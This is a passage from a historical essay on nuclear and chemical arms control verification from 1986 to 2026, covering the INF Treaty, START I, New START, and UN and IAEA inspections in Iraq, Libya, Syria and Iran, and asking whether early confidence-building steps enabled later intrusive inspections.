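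By then the Soviet Union had conceded much more. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had become Soviet leader in March 1985 and was reversing many of his predecessors' positions, accepted intrusive inspection of missiles in principle when he met President Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986. This was three weeks after the Stockholm agreement and before anybody had carried out an inspection under it, so his decision did not come from good experience with Stockholm inspectors.

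### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

American scientists had set up instruments on Soviet territory before the diplomats finished in Stockholm. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences for three seismic stations around the main Soviet nuclear test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and three around the American site in Nevada. In July an American team began recording at Karkaralinsk, roughly 200 kilometres from the Soviet test site.

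Gorbachev had stopped Soviet testing in August 1985 and was urging the United States to do the same. The stations suited his campaign because they made a test ban look easier to verify. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, its officials required the Americans to switch off their instruments during the explosions. The team could still record earthquakes and other distant events, which showed how well the region's rock carried seismic waves and therefore how small a test a distant station could detect.

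The stations were not part of any treaty, and the Reagan administration, which opposed a complete test ban, was not a party to the arrangement. Still, the stations showed that Soviet officials would tolerate foreigners with sensitive instruments near a closed military site. But the officials risked little, because they could have the instruments switched off during weapons tests.

### A channel for routine messages

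The 1963 hotline was for heads of government to use in an emergency. In the early 1980s two American senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, proposed permanent offices that would pass on more routine information, such as notices of upcoming missile launches or reports of incidents at sea. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed at Geneva in November 1985 to have experts study the idea. On 15 September 1987 their foreign ministers signed an agreement to create two Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry.

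The centres exchanged secure text and image messages by satellite and had no power to manage a crisis. The American centre had 17 staff and four computers, one of them a spare. The centres' original task was to send the missile-launch notices already required by the 1971 accidents agreement, along with messages about naval incidents.

Three months after the agreement on the centres was signed, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles made them the channel for all its data and notifications. In April 1988 officials settled the wording of more than three dozen standard messages. The milder measure helped the stricter one, because the treaty's negotiators needed a fast and reliable way to send many notices and the two countries had already agreed to create one. But the centres were hardly a separate earlier stage. They opened only in the spring of 1988, and the Soviet centre's director, General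 Vladimir Medvedev, later said that it received the treaty work in the autumn of 1987, while the treaty was still under negotiation. Harahan reports that Medvedev's centre was also put in charge of Soviet inspectors and escorts, a job that the Americans gave to a separate agency.

### How the INF measures fitted together

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in Washington on 8 December 1987, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and gave each side three years to destroy all of its own. The talks had been slow. The Soviets walked out in November 1983, and there were no negotiations in 1984, but the two sides later moved faster on verification. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, the United States presented a full verification scheme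 in March 1987, and by July the Soviet Union had agreed in principle to data exchange, witnessed destruction and inspection of missile sites.

A total ban is easier to check than a ceiling because, once the deadline has passed, a single missile anywhere is a violation. Until then, inspectors had to keep an account. The number of missiles a side should have had on any given day was

missiles remaining = missiles declared at the start − missiles destroyed + missiles newly made

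and the last term was supposed to be zero. The treaty's measures were useful together because they checked different parts of this sum.

The starting figure came from a memorandum signed with the treaty. SALT II had given only national totals, but the memorandum listed individual bases, with the latitude and longitude of each to the nearest second, site diagrams, and the number of items there. At the SS-20 missile base at Postavy, in what is now Belarus, it listed nine missiles, nine launchers, nine launch canisters and nine launcher shelters. The Soviet Union declared 130 sites, some in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and the United States declared 31. When the treaty took effect on 1 June 1988, the two governments updated their totals to 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles.

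Inspectors then had sixty days, from the start of July to the end of August, to check the lists against what was at each site. During these baseline inspections, a team of up to ten inspectors could spend 24 hours at a site and look inside any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a treaty item. The team leader and the host's escort signed a report of what they had counted.

The two sides exchanged revised data every six months, gave 30 days' notice before they began destroying missiles, and confirmed each change in the totals within 48 hours. A missile had to be at a declared place or travelling between two of them, and a journey could last no more than 25 days. The owner had to report each journey within 48 hours of its end, stating when and where the missile had set out and arrived, and where it had been at least once in every four days in transit. If a satellite photographed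 a missile away from the declared places, analysts could check the picture against the report.

Inspectors also watched the destruction, which took place at eight Soviet sites and four American ones. Soviet crews began on 22 July 1988 at Kapustin Yar, a test range in southern Russia. Each side could also destroy up to 100 missiles by launching them in the first six months. The last declared SS-20 was gone by 11 May 1991, three weeks before the deadline. The two sides eliminated 2,692 missiles in total, which matched the sum of their updated declarations.

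The treaty also had to guard against new production. The obvious place to cheat was the Soviet plant at Votkinsk, because the banned SS-20 looked like the permitted SS-25. Up to 30 Americans could live there for as long as 13 years, watching the gates day and night and patrolling the fence, but they could not go inside. The United States had no factory with a similar problem, and the treaty required a side without one to open a former production plant instead. The Soviet Union therefore received the same rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II, though its monitors had much less to look for.

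For the longer term, each side had a quota of short-notice inspections at declared and formerly declared sites, set at 20 a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. That makes 185 visits. If American inspectors had chosen at random among all 130 Soviet sites, any one site would have faced a 15% chance of a visit in each of the first three years, and 8% in each of the last five. The chance of at least one visit over the whole period would have been

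1 − (110/130)³ × (115/130)⁵ × (120/130)⁵ ≈ 0.78

or 78%. A few sites were exempt, including the factories, so the odds elsewhere were slightly better. A commander hiding missiles at a former base would probably have got away with it in any single year, but had poor prospects of doing so for the whole 13.

None of these rights extended to undeclared sites, since the United States had by then given up its demand to inspect anywhere. Satellites and other intelligence had to cover the rest of the country. To help them, the treaty let the United States ask the Soviet Union, six times a year, to open the shelter roofs at a base for its permitted road-mobile missiles and move the missiles into the open. The Soviet Union had six hours to do this and had to leave everything on display until twelve hours after the request. The treaty did not limit these missiles, but displaying them was meant to prevent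 banned ones from being hidden among them.

### Seven months from signature to inspection

The first inspectors set out on 1 July 1988, 206 days after the INF Treaty was signed. Much of what they needed did not exist when it was signed in December 1987. Brigadier General Eugene Daniel, who led the team planning the American side, recalled having no money, no staff and "just an operational concept embedded in the INF Treaty". The On-Site Inspection Agency opened in February 1988 with about 40 officers and two civilians in a vacant office at Coast Guard headquarters. By mid-March it had identified 200 inspectors.

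American and Soviet officials met in Moscow, Washington and Vienna that spring to settle more than a hundred practical matters, from aircraft call signs to whether inspectors could carry a compass. The two governments also differed over what the treaty meant, and the US Senate put off its final debate until they had signed a diplomatic note clarifying nine points. The Senate then approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5.

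In April and May, the agency also rehearsed inspections at American missile sites in Europe and the United States, with teams of Americans playing the Soviet inspectors and speaking Russian. General Roland Lajoie, the agency's director, insisted on starting on time, although two senior colleagues wanted to postpone the exercise. Robert Yablonski, one of the senior escorts, thought it was in the country's interest to make its mistakes during the rehearsals. Base commanders learned how much an inspection would disrupt their work and what it would take to organise one. The Soviet Union held similar rehearsals at its own sites.

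These rehearsals fit Baker's argument that using a method when the stakes are low makes officials less afraid of it. But they helped the governments carry out a commitment that the two leaders had already signed.

Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Kelley led the first American team, which flew from Frankfurt to Moscow on 1 July. Kelley named the site he wanted to see, an SS-20 base at Rechitsa in Byelorussia, only after the team arrived. The Soviets then had nine hours to get the team there. The inspection began at 4:01 the next morning, local time, after a briefing from the base commander, and Kelley declared it finished about eight hours later. Also on 1 July, 72 Soviet inspectors landed in California. For the rest of the summer, the US Air Force flew inspectors into or out of Moscow every day.

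Verification equipment and procedures lagged behind the diplomacy. Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, began studying how to monitor a factory's gates in late 1983 but did not settle on a design until late 1986, when the Pentagon wanted a full-scale demonstration within three months. The treaty also called for a neutron detector that could distinguish an SS-20, with three warheads, from the permitted SS-25, with one. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that American engineers finished it only after the signing. Inspectors worked under provisional rules for almost eighteen months, until the two governments formally adopted the detailed inspection procedures in December 1989.

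The laboratories coped because they had some longer-term research to draw on. The Office of Technology Assessment still thought earlier work would have helped the negotiators, who had to agree on what inspectors could do before anyone had fully tested the methods.

### Measuring each other's explosions

The INF rehearsals came after the signing, but in nuclear testing the two governments tried out the disputed method before ratification. The Senate had still not approved the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, and the Reagan administration wanted a more direct measurement than distant seismometers could provide.

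The method it favoured required people close to the weapon. Engineers drill a second hole beside the one holding the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave travels outward through the rock and crushes the cable, and instruments record how quickly the undamaged length gets shorter. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave. Over the useful part of the recording, the distance R that the shock has travelled by time t is approximately

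R = c · t^0.475 · Y^0.175

where Y is the yield and c depends mainly on the rock. The small exponent on Y is why measuring at close quarters is so demanding. Doubling the yield moves the shock front only about 13% further in the same time (2^0.175 ≈ 1.13). To keep the estimate within 30% of the true yield, the measurement of R has to be good to about 5%, or one metre in twenty. The visiting team therefore needs to know exactly where the two holes run, and its instruments end up within metres of a rival's nuclear device.

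Soviet experts preferred seismic methods. At the Moscow summit at the end of May 1988, the two governments agreed to try both in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Two years earlier, privately funded American scientists had been recording from a couple of hundred kilometres away from the Soviet site. Both explosions were planned to yield between 100 and 150 kilotons, close enough to the treaty's 150-kiloton limit to test the methods fairly.

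The experiment did not settle the argument over which method was better, and the negotiators kept both. Under the new protocol of June 1990, each side could measure any test the other planned above 50 kilotons, using either the cable or seismic stations inside the other country. It could also send inspectors to examine the rock at tests above 35 kilotons. The treaty took effect that December, 27 months after the second explosion.

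This is better evidence for learning by doing than anything in the history of the INF Treaty. Each government had a specific worry about what visitors might see or fail to measure. A single trial at each site addressed those worries, and the governments made their commitments afterwards. The trial also carried little political risk, because either side could have withdrawn without breaking a treaty.

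### Trial inspections and a plan in two phases

When the American and Soviet foreign ministers met in Wyoming in September 1989, they extended the same approach to long-range missiles and chemical weapons.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on principles for trying out verification measures before they had finished negotiating START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. INF inspectors had mostly dealt with missiles that were due to be destroyed. START would leave thousands of weapons in service, so inspectors would have to count the warheads on missiles that were still ready for use. The trials let each side learn how to show the number of warheads without revealing their design, and how to tell one type of bomber from another.

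The chemical weapons agreement was more deliberately gradual. In the first phase, each side would tell the other roughly how large its stockpile was and where it made and stored the weapons, and would allow visits to some of the sites. In the second, they would exchange detailed data about each site and send inspectors to check it. A worldwide ban on chemical weapons was under negotiation in Geneva, and the two largest owners wanted to know before signing it whether their declarations would prove accurate when checked.

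The two sides exchanged the general data in December 1989, three months after the meeting, and visits followed in 1990. The second phase did not begin until 1994, after the Soviet Union had broken up and more than a hundred countries had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention. Of all the agreements in this period, this one came closest to a written step-by-step plan, but its second phase still ran years late, even though the two sides had completed the first.

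### START I

Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed START I in Moscow on 31 July 1991. It limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers, carrying no more than 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. The inspection protocol alone ran to 74 pages. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) calls the treaty's verification system by far the most detailed up to that time.

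Much of START's verification system came from the INF Treaty. Both treaties had a regularly updated site-by-site database, notifications through the same two centres, baseline and short-notice inspections, witnessed destruction, and resident monitors at missile plants, including Votkinsk. The negotiators had planned from the beginning to reuse the system. In spring 1988, while the Senate was considering the INF Treaty, senior officials described it as a forerunner of START, and the START talks were already well advanced.

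The additions, including the warhead counts, dealt mainly with weapons that would stay in service. At exhibitions, each side displayed its missiles and bombers so that the other's inspectors would recognise them later. The two governments also agreed to stop encrypting nearly all radio data from missile tests and to exchange the recordings, which removed the main source of the quarrel over SALT II.

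| Step | Agreed | Time since previous row | First use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for satellites (ABM Treaty and SALT I) | May 1972 | – | October 1972 |
| Observers at peaceful nuclear explosions | May 1976 | 4 years | Never used |
| Agreed count of strategic forces (SALT II) | June 1979 | 3 years | At signature; treaty never in force |
| Inspection of army exercises (Stockholm) | September 1986 | 7 years 3 months | 1987 |
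| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | September 1987 | 1 year | Spring 1988 |
| Site lists, missile inspections, resident monitors (INF) | December 1987 | 3 months | July 1988 |
| Joint Verification Experiment | May 1988 | 6 months | August 1988 |
| Trial inspections and chemical weapons data (Wyoming) | September 1989 | 16 months | December 1989 |
| Warhead counts on missiles in service (START I) | July 1991 | 22 months | In force December 1994 |

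It took more than 14 years to get from the satellite clause to a right to inspect Soviet military exercises, and less than 15 months to get from there to resident monitors at a missile factory. The dates look less like steadily growing confidence than a long deadlock followed by a political change, after which the two governments agreed on several measures almost at once.

START I took 40 months to go from signature to entry into force, compared with six for the INF Treaty. The Soviet Union broke up within five months of the signing, leaving its long-range weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. All four countries had to become parties to the treaty, and all but Russia had to promise to give up the nuclear weapons on their territory. These conditions were met and the treaty entered into force in December 1994, and baseline inspections began the following March. The INF Treaty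 stayed in force in the meantime, so the Americans at Votkinsk continued to monitor the gates.

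## Fast inspections elsewhere and the end of the US–Russian system, 1991–2026

Inspectors with far wider powers were already at work in Iraq before Bush and Gorbachev signed START I. Over the next 25 years, inspectors also got into weapons sites in Libya, Syria and Iran within days or months of a political decision. Meanwhile, the US–Russian system, which had taken decades to build, was scaled back and then stopped working.

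### Iraq after the Gulf War

On 3 April 1991, five weeks after the fighting in the Gulf War ended, the United Nations Security Council passed a resolution setting the terms of a ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and anything it could use to make a nuclear bomb, and let inspectors confirm that it had done so. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear inspections, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. The first IAEA team started work in mid-May, six weeks after the resolution, and UNSCOM's first team followed in June.

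These inspectors could enter any site, declared or not, without notice. They could also copy documents, question staff and survey the country from the air. Iraq agreed because it had lost a war and could not freely export oil until it complied.

Iraqi officials obstructed the inspectors anyway. In late June, soldiers fired warning shots as a team photographed lorries carrying uranium-enrichment equipment away from a site near Fallujah. In September, guards kept another team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it refused to return documents about the nuclear weapons programme.

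Ordinary safeguards had missed the programme, and Baker credits its discovery with driving governments to strengthen nuclear inspection elsewhere. According to Mayhew and colleagues, this led to the Model Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997. It widened what countries must report and let inspectors go beyond declared facilities. Settling on these milder rights for other countries took six years, compared with the six weeks the agency had needed to get into a defeated country, and each government could still decline to sign.

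UNSCOM's access also showed how far inspection can expose a country. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. Iraq had complained for years about spies among the inspectors. The inspectors had already left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes.

Inspectors returned quickly once Iraq agreed to readmit them. The Security Council demanded new inspections on 8 November 2002, as American forces gathered in the region, and teams were visiting sites by 27 November. UNSCOM's successor had spent the intervening years training a roster of inspectors. The inspectors had found no revived nuclear programme when the United States invaded the following March.

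### Libya and South Africa

Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, announced on 19 December 2003 that his country would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Nine days later the head of the IAEA was touring Libyan nuclear sites with a team of inspectors. Libya agreed to act as if the Additional Protocol were already in force, which gave inspectors access to places it had never declared. American and British specialists worked alongside the agency, and in late January an American aircraft flew out about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment.

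The nine days make the process look faster than it was, because Libya had been negotiating in secret with Britain and the United States since March, and their experts had already visited some of the sites. Qaddafi wanted an end to sanctions and had just watched an American army overthrow the government of Iraq. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the worldwide ban on chemical weapons, checked the chemical part. But Qaddafi had kept back a further stock of mustard agent, which the new authorities declared after rebels overthrew him in 2011.

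South Africa opened up under less pressure. In 1993 its government disclosed that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons. Mayhew and colleagues record that it gave the IAEA "any time, anywhere" access so the agency could reconstruct the programme's history and confirm that nothing remained. South Africa had already decided it did not want the weapons, and it had few military secrets left at those sites.

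### Syria's chemical weapons

In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened to bomb Syria in response. Russia, Syria's main ally, agreed with the United States on an alternative plan on 14 September, and on 27 September the OPCW and the Security Council ordered Syria to carry it out. An advance team reached Damascus four days later, during a civil war.

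The decision let inspectors visit every site Syria declared, and in principle any other site named by a member of the chemical weapons treaty. Within four weeks they had visited 21 of the 23 declared sites. The other two were too dangerous to reach, and Syrian staff later filmed one of them for the inspectors with a sealed camera. By the end of October, Syria had wrecked its declared production equipment.

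Removing about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals from the country took until June 2014, several months longer than planned. Syria's list also turned out to be incomplete. Inspectors had moved very quickly through the sites on it, but their speed did little to guard against whatever Syria had left off. In April 2017 another sarin attack killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible.

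### Iran's two agreements

Iran's case looks most like a step-by-step process. On 24 November 2013 it made an interim deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran would freeze parts of its nuclear programme in return for limited relief from sanctions, which had roughly halved its oil exports. The deal took effect 57 days later, on 20 January 2014. IAEA inspectors were already in Iran under existing safeguards, but the deal gave them daily access to its two enrichment plants and let them see the workshops where it made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

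That arrangement held while the seven governments negotiated a fuller one, which they concluded on 14 July 2015. It let the IAEA continuously monitor centrifuge parts for 20 years and uranium supplies for 25. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, the dispute had to end within 24 days. The agreement did not take full effect until 16 January 2016, mainly because Iran first had to remove thousands of centrifuges and ship out most of its enriched uranium.

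Good experience with the interim deal probably did help here, because each side could see the other keeping its word before giving up anything larger. But President Trump withdrew the United States from the resulting agreement in May 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was in compliance. Iran cut back the inspectors' access in February 2021, and it suspended cooperation with the agency in July 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites.

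### Quick work by existing agencies

| Case | Political decision | New inspections begin | Interval | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | 3 April 1991 | Mid-May 1991 | 6 weeks | IAEA, then UNSCOM |
| Iraq, 2002 | 8 November 2002 | 27 November 2002 | 19 days | IAEA and UNSCOM's successor |
| Libya | 19 December 2003 | 28 December 2003 | 9 days | IAEA, with US and British experts; later OPCW |
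| Syria | 27 September 2013 | 1 October 2013 | 4 days | OPCW, with UN support |
| Iran, interim deal | 24 November 2013 | 20 January 2014 | 8 weeks | IAEA |
| Iran, full agreement | 14 July 2015 | 16 January 2016 | 6 months | IAEA |

The INF Treaty's inspectors needed almost seven months to prepare, partly because the United States first had to create an inspection agency. In most of these later cases, a trained agency already existed. UNSCOM was the exception, and it borrowed specialists from governments. Preparing inspectors, equipment and procedures therefore takes from days to months, depending largely on whether an organisation already exists to do it.

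The politics were very different from those of START. None of these countries had the right to inspect the countries demanding access, and most of them faced air strikes, invasion or severe sanctions if they refused. The governments pressing for speed did not have to prepare their own bases for inspection or risk exposing their own secrets. The United States could not have imposed such terms on the Soviet Union, and neither the United States nor China could impose them on the other now.

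Later governments could also see what happened to the countries that complied. In 2011, as NATO aircraft helped overthrow Qaddafi, North Korea's foreign ministry called Libya's disarmament a trick to leave the country open to attack.

### Better relations and lighter checks

By 2002 relations between Washington and Moscow were much warmer than in 1991, and the two governments responded by asking for less verification. The Moscow Treaty of that year required each country to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012, but it contained no verification measures. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told senators that none were necessary because "neither side has an interest in evading the terms of the treaty".

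Officials expected START I's inspections to fill the gap. The Congressional Research Service explains that they could not, because the Moscow Treaty never defined which warheads counted. Each side therefore declared a number that the other could not confirm.

START I expired on 5 December 2009, after 15 years in force, and the Americans at Votkinsk left as it ended. Its replacement, New START, took effect on 5 February 2011, and inspections resumed that April, after a gap of 16 months.

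| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Short-notice inspections a year | 28 | 18, many doing two of the old jobs at once |
| Russian sites open to inspection | 60 | About 34 |
| Missile factories | Resident monitors | 48 hours' notice before a missile leaves |
| Warheads | One agreed number for each type of missile | The actual number on each missile |
| Data from missile tests | Nearly all tests | At most five launches a year |
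| Serial numbers | Mobile missiles only | All missiles and heavy bombers |

New START was stricter in one important way, because inspectors could choose a missile and check exactly how many warheads it carried, not just that the number stayed within a maximum. A separate cover over each warhead hid its design.

Most of the other changes made the system lighter, for reasons that made sense in 2010. American officials had spent 15 years counting Russian missiles and no longer worried much about a hidden stockpile left over from the Cold War. Soviet factories had built dozens of long-range missiles a year in the 1980s, while Russia was adding six or seven. An American inspector at Votkinsk called the job "very monotonous" because months could pass without a missile to inspect. Russia resisted sharing test data because it was developing new missiles and the United States was only testing old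 ones, so the Americans would have learned more from an equal exchange.

Between 2002 and 2010, contrary to the step-by-step model, growing confidence mostly reduced the demand for intrusive checks.

New START drew on experience and data from START I. Both negotiating teams included former inspectors, and they finished the new treaty within a year of the presidents' decision to negotiate it. The two sides reused START I's final data, last updated in July 2009, so they could skip the baseline inspections that had opened the earlier treaties. In New START's first eleven months, the Americans carried out 16 inspections and the Russians 17. The two sides kept their expertise because the gap between the treaties was short and both governments wanted to continue.

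Inspections under the INF Treaty stopped on schedule in 2001, and in 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile. The treaty's dispute commission never resolved the matter, and the United States withdrew in 2019. Mayhew and colleagues blame the collapse partly on the two governments' failure to use the commission fully. They suggest raising such complaints early and in private, before public accusations become fixed policy.

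### New START comes apart

New START's inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. By June 2022 the United States was ready to receive Russian inspectors again, according to the US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). In August, Russia refused an American inspection. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, reports that Russia complained of unequal access for its own inspectors and called off a meeting of the treaty's commission in November.

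Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. A year later, President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. According to The Republic, an American newspaper, he argued that Russia could not let Americans into its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies were openly seeking its defeat. On 28 February 2023, Russia stopped sending the data and notifications required by the treaty. The United States withheld its data update a month later, and in June it stopped sending notifications and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors.

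More than 25 years of inspections had not shielded the treaty from the wider dispute between the two countries. Each side had learned from them how to run an inspection cheaply and without revealing much, but Putin's objection was not about expense or secrecy.

Russia promised to stay within the treaty's limits, including 1,550 deployed warheads. Its last declaration, in September 2022, had put the total at 1,549. American officials then had to judge compliance mainly with satellites and other intelligence. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the US State Department had high confidence that Russia had committed no large-scale violation in 2024, but thought it might have gone slightly over the limit for part of the year. For 2025 the department judged that Russia had "likely exceeded" the limit, though again not on a large scale, according to the Arms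 Control Association's *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile*.

Inspections would not necessarily have settled this. Suppose Russia had 500 missiles ready for use and put undeclared warheads on 50 of them. Ten inspections a year, each counting the warheads on one randomly chosen missile, would have had a chance of finding at least one of

1 − C(450,10)/C(500,10) ≈ 0.65

or about 65%. If only 10 missiles carried extra warheads, the chance would have been about 18%. The small excess that worried American officials is the kind that inspectors would usually have missed in any one year. The State Department conceded that resuming inspections and data exchanges would have left some uncertainty. The declarations were perhaps the larger loss, because they had given analysts a warhead total for every missile and submarine base, and a false figure carried some risk of exposure.

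### Since the treaty expired

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year, without verification. Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Trump wanted a better agreement instead, and that American officials hoped to cover China's growing arsenal and all of Russia's nuclear weapons. Russia's foreign minister said his country would respect the old limits as long as the United States did.

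Negotiations had not started six months later, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), a Russian newspaper article whose title means "How the American 'best' became the enemy of the good". *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reported that the Kremlin's spokesman said in late September that talks should have begun "yesterday". The spokesman expected them to take a long time whenever they began.

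On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement set out no steps towards limits. The statement repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 formula that a nuclear war "must never be fought". Xi's published remarks left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it joins any arms control, but it is unclear whether China has dropped that demand. China last held nuclear arms control talks with the United States in November 2023, and declined to continue them because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

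Some milder US–Russian arrangements have outlived New START, although *New START Expiry* (2026), from the London defence institute RUSI, calls the treaty the last remaining piece of US–Russian arms control. It was the last to limit weapons. A 1988 agreement requires advance notice of long-range missile launches, and a 1989 agreement requires it for large exercises of strategic forces. In 2023, the United States continued to send both kinds of notice after it had stopped sending those required by New START. Russia said that year that it would keep sending its launch notices. In May 2026, three months after New START expired, the Kremlin said it had told the United States about a test of its new Sarmat missile, according to the military news site Space War.

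The notices probably survived because they belonged to separate agreements and took little effort to send. They also protect the sender, since neither government wants the other to mistake a test for an attack. Goodwill over such notices has limits. In August 2026 the United States and 40 other countries urged all states to give at least a day's notice of long-range missile and space launches. Russia's foreign ministry criticised the appeal, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT (*В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет*, 2026).

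The most intrusive measures generally ended first. The factory monitors left in 2009, inspections stopped in 2020, exchanges of treaty data and notifications stopped in 2023, and the limits themselves expired in 2026. Satellite monitoring and launch notices continue. This order is partly due to the pandemic, which halted inspections, but intrusive measures are also easier to block. Every inspection needs visas, aircraft and escorts, so the host can stop it by doing nothing, whereas satellites don't need the host's permission.

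The number of trained people is shrinking more slowly. Negotiators in 2010 could draw on inspectors who had worked months earlier, but when New START expired, nobody had inspected a missile base under it for almost six years. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* adds that budget cuts at the State Department and other American agencies have left the government less able to carry out a new agreement. Mayhew and colleagues worry about a shortage of experienced negotiators, and have run a three-day workshop in which 25 officials and experts practised negotiating verification.

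The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit one another's sites any time soon. It suggests an agreement that relies on government and commercial satellites to count launchers and track bombers. This would be close to the verification that the United States and the Soviet Union started with in 1972. The cameras are better now, but satellites still could not count the warheads inside a missile.

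### Fewer new agreements with inspectors

The US–Russian decline fits a wider pattern, according to *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues. Using an Uppsala University database, they sorted 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how compliance is checked. Nearly 40% had no oversight. There were 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, one of which was New START.

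The study calls this the "Great Expiry", but its figures count new agreements, not expired ones, and it dates only two losses, the INF Treaty and New START. It came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, and its categories are rough. It defines the highest level of oversight as checking by an independent body such as the IAEA, but its examples include INF and START, under which the rival governments inspected each other, and SALT, which had no inspectors.

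A count of new treaties also leaves out inspections that spread under older ones. Well over a hundred countries have brought an Additional Protocol into force, most of them since 2000. The inspectors who went to Syria in 2013 were enforcing a convention signed twenty years earlier. The decline is clearest in agreements between major military powers.

Wan and colleagues give two explanations for the productive years. They first say that strong verification needs mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable, and later that the most durable systems appeared when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to detect it. The second explanation fits the record better. Washington and Moscow agreed on their most intrusive inspections while they still feared each other's missiles, and in 2002, when they were on good terms, they signed a treaty with no verification.

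## Whether the early steps made the later ones possible

Verification between Washington and Moscow did become more intrusive over time. Mayhew and colleagues caution that the progression was not linear, and attribute it to practical experience, new technology and the discovery of gaps in older methods. But the order of the measures does not show that the early ones led to the later ones. There are four main explanations for the sudden deepening of the late 1980s:

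- Accumulated trust: each side saw the other keep modest promises, and so accepted larger ones.
- A change in Soviet policy: after 1985 Gorbachev dropped his predecessors' objections to inspectors.
- Need: treaties began to cover things that satellites could not count, such as mobile missiles, warheads and the destruction of weapons.
- American politics: senators and voters who thought the Soviet Union cheated wanted stricter proof before they would accept another treaty.

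All four could be partly true, but two facts help distinguish them. Relations were poor from 1979 to 1985, just before the largest advance. In August 1987, when Moscow seemed ready to accept inspections almost anywhere, Washington withdrew its own demand for them.

### The American retreat of 1987

In March 1987 American negotiators proposed letting inspectors look for intermediate-range missiles anywhere, at any time. The Soviet Union surprised them by accepting the idea, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), a collection of declassified records with commentary. In April Gorbachev offered George Shultz, the American secretary of state, more extensive checks than the United States was prepared to accept.

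American officials now had to think seriously about Soviet inspectors in the United States. In ADST's oral history *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016), Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, recalls that his team would think of a way to hide a missile, draft a tougher rule to prevent it, and then find a way round the new rule the next day. Every rule also applied to American sites. Robert Linhard, an official on the National Security Council, called this the "Fruit Loops problem" because the American draft would have let the Soviets demand entry to a Kellogg's cereal factory.

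The security agencies had more practical worries. Time magazine reported that the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies resisted the proposal because they feared Moscow would agree to it. A Pentagon official said the thought of Soviet inspectors in a Martin Marietta missile plant "drove our people up the wall". In August the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, added to the pressure by proposing very strict inspections of chemical weapons installations, missile sites and factories.

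The United States reduced its inspection demands on 24 August, according to *The Verification Issue* (Dewey, 1987), a critical paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation. The United States had wanted short-notice inspections at all facilities, and permanent monitors at certain plants that made, assembled, repaired or stored the missiles. It now wanted short-notice inspections only at a handful of sites chosen in advance, none of them in Europe, and no permanent monitors. It still asked for detailed data, inspections to check the data, and inspectors present when the missiles were destroyed.

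The White House explained that Gorbachev had agreed in July to ban the missiles worldwide, so there would soon be no factories or launch sites left to inspect. A total ban is easier to check, but the FBI and the CIA had objected for a different reason, and the negotiators later restored some of what Washington had dropped. The treaty they finished in December was stricter than the August position but much narrower than the March one. It placed monitors at the Votkinsk plant and allowed short-notice inspections at bases in Europe.

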